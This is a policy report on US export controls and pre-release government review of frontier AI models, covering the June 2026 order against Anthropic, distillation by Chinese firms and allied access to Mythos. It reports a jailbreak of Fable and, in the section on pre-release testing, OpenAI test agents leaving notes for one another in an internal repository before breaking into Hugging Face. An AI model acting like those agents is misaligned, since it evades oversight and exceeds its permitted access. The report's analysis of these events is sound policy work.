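The US government has mostly not restricted open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes how a January 2025 export rule on closed weights exempted published ones, and the federal framework for early access to new models also excludes open ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that they should be subject to the rules for reducing risk. That position fits the evidence on K3 better than a ban or an exemption,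 though American rules could bind only American developers and companies that host foreign models in the United States.

By mid-October 2026, the government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for distillation, according to Zhou. Two proposals in Congress were narrower. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A provision in the Senate's defense bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from Moonshot and nine other Chinese developers, along with models substantially derived from theirs.

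Some people would rather compete with the Chinese models than restrict them. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the government should make safer American open-weight models a national priority. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House's August list of 15 critical technologies did not include open-weight AI. Private companies have done more. In October, the American startup Reflection AI published Beam, a model with 501 billion weights, less than a fifth as many as K3.

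The lobbying has continued, and on December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

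## US export controls on model weights and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

American officials could not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, but they have far more power over the closed models of American companies. Much of that power comes from export law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses, gives each a classification number and decides which exports need a license. In January 2025, BIS used the list to restrict who could hold the weights of advanced models. In June 2026, the department went further, restricting who could use two of Anthropic's models.

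### The 2025 rule on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced the first export control on model weights a week before President Biden left office. It created classification 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold Biden's 2023 executive order used for reporting.

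BIS chose to control weights because the other parts of a model are often easier to get and a single leak could not be undone. The rule also restricted exports of the advanced chips that a rival would need to train equivalent weights.

The threshold used computing power as a proxy for a model's ability. BIS thought controls on smaller models would be useless, since their weights were already stored around the world and foreign companies offered similar models. But a fixed threshold becomes a worse measure of ability as training methods improve. If they keep improving at the pace seen up to 2023, a developer could match a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model two years later with about an eighth as many operations, and the rule would not apply to the new model. BIS promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

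BIS exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It knew of no open-weight model above the threshold. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them. The effective threshold would therefore have risen each time a stronger open model was published, and closed models weaker than Kimi K3 would probably have become exempt.

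A company needed a license to send any other weights to any country, and BIS would normally refuse. The main exception was for companies based in the United States or 18 favored places: Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and 11 other European countries. India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland were not among them. Companies from the favored places could also keep weights in a sufficiently secure data center in other countries, except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

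According to the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the security conditions included a kind of egress limit, which required the data center to cap the output of every interface to the weights at what that interface needed for its legitimate function. If someone could still extract the weights through an interface within six months, that interface could do only narrow tasks, such as answering prompts.

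The 2026 order covered two groups that the rule had left alone. The rule put no new restrictions on people who used a model over the internet, because BIS wanted the world to benefit from American models without holding copies of them. It also exempted the permanent foreign employees of companies based in the United States and the favored places, so Anthropic or OpenAI could have let a Chinese or Indian engineer work with the weights in California.

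The control on weights never took practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it argued "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*).

### The order of June 12, 2026

In the second week of June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable was a limited version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to only a few customers because of its hacking ability. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model.

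In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered customers in London and Toronto, foreign students in Boston and Anthropic's foreign staff in San Francisco. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security described the method as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

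Anthropic complained that the letter did not specify the security concern, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Officials and their allies explained the concern in the press instead. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. He said the jailbreak could give users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness".

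Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak and used it to identify a few minor software flaws. The company said that the government already knew about these flaws and that other public models could find them too. A security researcher who had seen the findings took a similar view, saying in the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* that the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

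The public evidence doesn't establish how serious the jailbreak was, but it gives some reason to doubt that the jailbreak was the whole explanation for the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and it was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in February. Officials had also tried earlier to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The order came ten days after Executive Order 14409 made government testing before release voluntary.

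Lutnick partly relaxed the order on June 26. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a second letter allowed Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The partners were US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter made no exemption for Fable 5, so for a few days some foreign employees could use Mythos 5 but not this weaker model.

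The same day, OpenAI released its newest model to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) described this as letting the administration screen the model's users. OpenAI had received no export order, which suggests the letter to Anthropic affected how other companies behaved.

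On June 30, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" (the chance that the models would reach people who should not have them). Anthropic restored Fable with additional filters against hacking, which for a while also caught some ordinary programming requests. The company passed those requests to an older model. Anthropic also promised the government early access to models and safeguards, information about jailbreaks and misuse, and resources for joint research. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials. The new filters suggest that the jailbreak was worth fixing, though Anthropic had reason to agree to them either way because its best products were switched off.

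### Whether use is an export

Lutnick's order assumed that someone who sends a prompt to a model and reads the reply has received an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. Whether it was lawful depends on a few definitions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines in detail.

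An export usually means sending something across a border, but it can also happen inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague, the law treats this as an export to India, called a deemed export. The colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residence determines the country, so an engineer born in China who later became Canadian counts as Canadian.

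A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, which means the technology or code itself has to be revealed. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one. Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights, architecture or source code.

BIS had also taken this view of ordinary software, concluding in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using a program on someone else's computer over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have that power. The bill is evidence of this but not proof, because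 legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

The treatment of object code also counts against the order. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run but people can hardly follow. Giving a foreign colleague in the United States source code for controlled software can be a deemed export, but giving them only the object code is not, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. If handing over the whole program as object code is not a release, it is hard to see why letting someone send the program questions would be.

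Weights fit the law better. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". A company could object that weights resemble object code, since computers run them and people can't read them. The 2025 rule explicitly listed weights as technology, which would have answered this objection, but that listing is gone. The objection would help only with foreign staff inside the United States, because the object-code exclusion doesn't cover copies sent abroad.

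A control on weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, possibly including some of the people needed to fix the jailbreak. It would not have affected customers, because the weights stay on the company's servers.

Rozenshtein suggests that the order could also rest on treating some of the models' answers as controlled technology. Export law defines technology broadly, as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model writes out instructions for building a controlled cyber weapon, that answer may well qualify, and sending it to a foreigner clearly releases it. But this would justify blocking only the dangerous answers, unless Anthropic's filters could not separate them from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute. The letter also named the models themselves and did not say which controlled items their answers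 could help someone build.

The two legal provisions cited in the letter do not fill the gap. One concerns exports that might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied equally to Canadians. The other lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That may be enough to make a new model a controlled item, but it doesn't make using the model an export.

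The Treasury Department's sanctions come closer in one respect, since those on Russia already cover some cloud services. But they rest on a different law, which protects the free flow of "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. A cleaner option under export law would be a published control that sets technical criteria for dangerous models and applies to every developer. Mayer Brown points out that BIS could use a temporary category on its list for this.

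### The argument from distillation

The government's best argument rests on distillation. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability from its answers, letting the rival use the model may gradually transfer the technology, even if each answer reveals very little.

American officials have described foreign companies' distillation of American models as a large and deliberate effort. In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillation let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint warning about six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

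The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. MeriTalk lists the targets as versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok. The companies spread their requests over many accounts and platforms, CyberScoop reported. In the warning, the agencies matched each company with the models it targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

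Distillation on this scale is cheap. At $15 per million output tokens, the price most hosts charge for Kimi K3, a billion tokens cost $15,000. The warning also weakens the comparison with object code, because BIS could dismiss reverse engineering as a theoretical possibility, but its sister agencies now describe distillation as routine.

Even so, distillation doesn't justify the order of June 12. The copier gets some of the model's abilities but not its weights, and still needs chips, engineers, its own model to train and a very large number of answers from the original. A rule aimed at distillation would limit how much one customer can extract or require heavy users to prove who they are, whereas Lutnick's order applied even to a Canadian lawyer's first question. The officials who defended the order in June talked about a jailbreak, which is a different problem. Harvard Law Review expected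 the government to make the distillation argument in court.

A ban on foreign users would also do little against companies that already hide their identity by using other people's accounts, unless developers checked the identity of every customer. Such checks would make the products harder to use, and Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against ease of use. Technical defenses, like those Anthropic reported in October, may be more promising.

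### The lawsuit

A court nearly had to decide whether using a model counts as an export. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued the government in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It argued that the order exceeded what Congress had authorized in the export control and emergency powers laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the models and their answers were informational materials.

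Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The judge never ruled on the order as a result. When Lutnick withdrew the order, he said the risk had changed. He did not say the department had lacked the authority to issue it, so he or a successor could send a similar letter to another company.

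The next order would also be difficult to challenge. A company that receives such a letter has to comply within hours, while a lawsuit takes months. If officials lift the order in the meantime, the company has little reason to continue a costly case against the government that regulates it. Anthropic did not object in principle to the government having such a power, but it wanted Congress to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should write the standards.

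### Nationality as a test

Nationality was an odd test for the danger that officials described in June, because a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital in Toronto lost access. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the order covered foreigners mainly because export law was the only legal tool immediately available, though some Europeans saw it as a kill switch aimed at them. IAPP's explanation is plausible, since the order cut off Americans too and singling out allies did nothing in particular for American security.

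The nationality test makes more sense for people with access to the weights, because theft by a foreign state is one of the main worries. A government can pressure its own citizens, especially if they have family at home or plan to return. Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files, is a Chinese national, so a nationality rule would have covered him unless he was a US permanent resident.

That exception is large. A Chinese citizen with a green card is not a foreign person under the rules, although Chinese officials can threaten their relatives as easily as those of a Chinese citizen without one. The test would also miss Americans who sell secrets, hackers who steal an American employee's password, and AI agents, which have no nationality. Because a deemed export depends on the recipient's most recent citizenship or residence, a rule that favored allies would also admit a spy who had first become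 a Canadian citizen.

A nationality rule would reduce the risk more if foreign staff are more likely to leak than their American colleagues. If foreign staff make up 30 percent of the people with access to the weights, and each is three times as likely as an American colleague to leak them, excluding them would remove about 56 percent of the expected leaks (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7)). If they are equally likely to leak, excluding them would remove 30 percent, the same as excluding that many people at random. Limiting access to the few people who need it, whatever their nationality, can reduce the risk by much more.

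The rule would exclude many researchers. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), from the think tank MacroPolo, looked at researchers whose papers NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2022. Among the top fifth or so who worked in the United States, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China, 37 percent in the United States and 25 percent elsewhere, so almost two-thirds had probably come from abroad.

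Those figures overstate how many people a nationality rule would exclude. Many of the researchers will have become permanent residents or citizens since their first degree, and the survey didn't count them separately. If half of those educated abroad have done so, the rule would exclude nearly a third of the group. The survey also covered both universities and companies, and frontier developers may employ a different mix. But losing even a tenth of its best researchers would hurt a company, and some of them would join competitors abroad, taking their know-how with them.

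How much a rule disrupts a company depends heavily on what it covers. Few people need to read raw weights, and a company could reserve that access for US citizens and permanent residents while foreign colleagues ran experiments through a restricted interface. A rule that also covered training code would be much more disruptive, because most researchers work with the code every day. The June order was broader still because it kept foreign employees from even using the models, which any American with an account would have been free to do.

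For staff at foreign data centers that stored weights, the 2025 rule relied on work history and ties instead of citizenship. Operators were not to give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country. People who had worked for companies from those countries needed additional vetting. This test would exclude an American who had once worked for a Chinese military laboratory but could clear a Chinese citizen who had only worked in California. Neither this test nor a passport check would catch a spy with a clean work history. Interviews and rules on reporting foreign contacts, like those in the draft SL5 standard, are more likely to find one.

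## The US government's early access to unreleased models

In June 2026, Anthropic promised officials early access to its models, extending an arrangement almost two years old. According to MeriTalk, the government announced its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Under these agreements, the AI Safety Institute, a new unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would receive each company's major new models for testing before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

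### What the testing agreements allow

The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

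NIST describes the access only in outline. Developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities that refusals might otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

Testing a model without its safeguards requires only the ability to use it, so the weights can stay with the company. But an account with access to such a model would be worth more to a hacker than an ordinary account, so it needs better protection.

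It is less clear what classified testing involves. A classified network normally has no connection to a company's public servers, so testing on one probably requires a copy of the model inside the network. NIST's wording is consistent with officials running the machines, which would give the government custody of the weights, or with the company installing and operating the model itself, perhaps in its own secure facility.

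### The text of Executive Order 14409

The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, made early access more urgent. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, gave the leading role to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department, which had run the testing until then, received only a consulting role.

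Under the text the White House issued, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's hacking ability with a classified test. The director of the NSA then decides whether it is over the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners who will get the model next, to help protect critical infrastructure.

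The 30 days come before the release to those partners, and the order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public may wait much longer than a month. The order's test also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify. Such a model could still go to the Commerce Department's center, whose work includes biological and chemical risks.

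Federal access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and to limits on use and disclosure. These are best read as rules for the officials who receive the model, since giving them access adds people who could leak it. The order gave officials 60 days to design a framework that would set the details. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer whose model leaked from a federal laboratory would need another legal basis to sue.

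Another clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits what officials can do under that section but leaves their powers under other laws unchanged, including any power to block a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

### What leaked about the framework

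The White House said it had met its August 1 deadline for its AI framework but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On August 4 it went over the document with a small group of companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, and that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

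Most public information comes from people briefed on those meetings. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, they describe a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities that poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release. Officials from several agencies conduct the review, and they asked companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

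During the review, the model has to be in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" but did not say whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, but it could also mean federal employees, which would fit the order's concern with insider risk.

If the limit applies to federal staff, restricting access to a short list of testers is ordinary good practice and places no burden on the company. If it applies to the developer's staff, the company might have to stop using its best model for up to a month, just when that model could be writing much of the company's code. That would be a real burden, but it would also reduce the risk from companies' internal use of powerful models, which reviews before release tend to miss.

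Testing a model shortly before release lets officials see nearly the same version that customers will use, but it comes too late to prevent trouble during development. According to an account of a security conference that Nolan cites, OpenAI traced its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to early May, when agents in tests of an unreleased model had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal code repository. A review in the last month before that model's release might have found that it was good at hacking, but the break-in could already have happened by then.

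### The models reviewed so far

The clearest case of federal involvement before a release is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In late June, before the framework was ready, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer the model at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on June 26, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news". Officials approved a broad launch by July 8.

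GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, is an obvious candidate for review under the finished framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the model for more safety testing, then gave selected organizations access a few days before ordinary customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That sequence resembles the one in the order, but OpenAI had its own reasons for caution, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the NSA designated Astra or that officials had it for 30 days.

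The administration has since added to these arrangements without publishing the framework. At the end of September, the heads of the largest AI companies signed what Trump called a "morally binding" agreement to keep robust internal controls and have outside auditors check them. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact*, companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private, and the agreement mentions no penalties. Trump also ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

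Control of the center is also shifting. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on October 12 that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. According to its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center leads unclassified evaluations, while the order puts the classified test under the security agencies. Developers may therefore have to deal with two sets of testers, with the White House supervising both.

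### The case for seeing models first

Supporters of early access argue that the government should learn what a model can do before criminals and foreign spies do. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals or power stations, officials would want to know in time to fix them. The order provides for a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check reported flaws and coordinate fixes. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

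The head start is useful but short. By the shorter of the British institute's two estimates, an open model matches a new closed model's hacking ability four months after the closed model's release. If that is right, an extra 30 days gives the government five months to prepare instead of four. A federal agency could fix its most exposed systems in that time, but a rural hospital gains nothing from the extra month unless someone tells it what to fix. Much of the benefit therefore depends on the clearinghouse and the partner stage.

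The NSA protects government networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it sometimes has a reason to keep a software flaw secret and use it. A model that finds hundreds of flaws would sharpen that conflict. Putting the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse may help, but Representative Lori Trahan objects to the whole arrangement. She told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Trahan is a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would create a civilian-led system.

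Some supporters of early testing did not want an executive order. In May, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the voluntary agreements were enough and that any regulatory chokepoint would become a political tool for a later administration. It endorsed a proposal for companies to share models with substantially new abilities a few weeks before release. The order set up a similar arrangement a month later, which suggests that the main dispute is over who sets the terms and what happens to a company that declines, rather than over early access itself.

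### Secret criteria

Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* that only companies in the process will learn the framework's details. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors stronger AI rules, compared the framework to a rulebook for protecting the public and said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

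The government has good reasons to keep the test itself secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and the questions might reveal which weaknesses worry the NSA most. But these reasons don't apply to the definition of a covered model, the time limits, the rules for choosing partners or the security duties. The order requires a classified test but not a secret framework, so officials could publish the rules and keep the questions classified.

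Secrecy also makes the threshold hard to follow. Under Biden's order, a company could tell from the size of a training run whether it had to report, but now it has to ask the NSA. If the agency designates its model, many of the engineers who would have to respond may not be allowed to see the evidence because they lack security clearances.

Smaller companies and developers of open models have different complaints. Companies outside the August meetings could not find out whether the framework affected them. The exemption for open models, which Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, may help companies trying to catch up, since they face fewer obstacles. But some told Nolan they worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. They were also unsure whether they could submit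 an open model voluntarily.

The government could easily reduce this commercial worry by stating publicly that a review is not an endorsement, or by letting any developer request a review. The exemption's effect on security is harder to fix. The exemption leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American framework would have had little influence over their developers anyway. The center can still test those models once they are available, as it did with Kimi K3, but usually not early enough for officials to prepare.

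### Whether the framework is a license

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The liberal think tank bases this on several facts taken together: officials decide which models need review and who gets them early, they took Anthropic's models off the market in June, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted a limited launch it had not planned. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually favors light regulation, likewise told Nolan that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

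The order creates no penalty for refusing, and a company that released a covered model without review would not violate it. That is only a partial answer, because a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product will hesitate to refuse a request. GPT-5.6 gives the critics some support, because OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request and waited for approval to expand it. Still, a 12-day delay for one model is weak evidence of a licensing system. If a company declined a request and then released its model without trouble, that would be good evidence that the framework is voluntary.

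If the government does have a veto, the lack of published rules makes it easier to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines officials making the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, a trusted partner before an election, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The Center acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But outsiders could not easily detect such favoritism, because they don't know the criteria. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects more generally that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

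The threat of a ban could also make the tests less informative, because a company that expects its test results to be used against it has a reason to submit a weaker version of its model or to answer questions narrowly. In June, the center that tested models and the office that controlled exports both answered to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Moving three officials to the White House would not remove this incentive for companies.

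Some critics think the framework is too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the order a sound basis for regulation but thinks it should have been mandatory. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. Congress could address both sets of complaints with a statute that requires testing and gives companies published criteria and a right to appeal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It also reports that several senators have written to the administration asking for information about the framework.

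### Federal systems as a target

Early access gives thieves another target. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and safety tests. The answers may contain valuable know-how, even if no weights leave the company.

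The risk the review adds depends mainly on whether the government holds a copy. If any site with a model's weights has a 10 percent chance of losing them in a given year, a federal copy that exists for 30 days adds a risk of about 0.9 percent (1 − 0.9<sup>30/365</sup>). Ten such reviews in a year would add about an 8 percent chance of losing at least one model. If officials kept the copies instead of deleting them, the risk would continue, and one break-in could expose all ten models.

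The high-security storage in the leaked framework is meant to address this worry, and a classified network may well be harder to break into than a company whose security is at or below RAND's SL3. But a second copy adds risk even if it is safer than the first, and suspected Chinese hackers have reportedly breached sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Access logs are more useful for investigating a theft than for preventing one.

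Officials can avoid most of the added risk by testing on the developer's machines, though the developer could then watch classified tests. Company staff with security clearances could supervise the machines without seeing the test questions, but this would take time to arrange. The government would still have to protect its results, because a list of unfixed flaws that a model found in American software would be valuable to a spy even without access to the model.

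## Britain and the European Union's access to Claude Mythos

British and EU officials want early access to powerful AI models for much the same reasons as US officials, but most of the companies that build these models are under US authority. Anthropic's Claude Mythos models became the main test of how much access US allies would get.

Britain's AI Security Institute wanted to test each model's capabilities before release. The EU mostly wanted Mythos for defense, so that its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and European companies could look for flaws in their own software. Both purposes require being able to use the model, but not having its weights.

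### The preview and the EU's exclusion

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, the company let selected organizations use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers could exploit them. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the initial number of partners at roughly 50. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

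The British institute also had access to the preview in April. Mythos was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the simulated network attack that the institute later used to test Kimi K3, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. A month later, a newer version succeeded in six of ten, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. That difference could be luck, but the newer version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it.

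The European Commission spent weeks asking for the preview and held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting it. In *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026), Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers and as little risk of leaks and bureaucracy as possible. He said the British institute had a proven record, while the EU's AI Office was an "unknown quantity". The AI Office also enforces the EU's AI law, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that developers hesitate to open their models to a regulator.

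According to Schaefer, the White House opposed any wider access to Mythos on security grounds. The public evidence doesn't show whether this opposition mattered more than Anthropic's own caution. OpenAI, meanwhile, was sharing its GPT-5.5-Cyber model with the EU, so European defenders had some help.

On June 2, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Glasswing. Around the same time, Anthropic agreed to give ENISA access to Mythos 5, the preview's successor, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

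### From the June order to the October reversal

The US export order of June 12 stopped all foreign use of Mythos 5 within days of the offer to ENISA. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the EU as losing its access, but ENISA had probably not started using the model, so it lost only promised access.

Mythos 5 became available again on June 26, but only to American organizations. The controls ended on June 30, but the EU still did not get the access it had been promised. The next day, a Commission spokesperson was still looking forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. ENISA did not begin using Mythos 5 until about September 10, three months after selected partners had received it, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*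 (2026) reported.

Britain regained access sooner, and its institute was testing Mythos 5 by July. But on September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners without first giving it to the institute. The *Financial Times* reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organizations did receive Mythos 5.1. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that ENISA did not have the model either.

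Anthropic did not explain the decision, but a likely reason is a White House request that Politico reported on September 24. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan, 2026). When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it had also limited the model to US organizations and mentioned working with the government to widen access.

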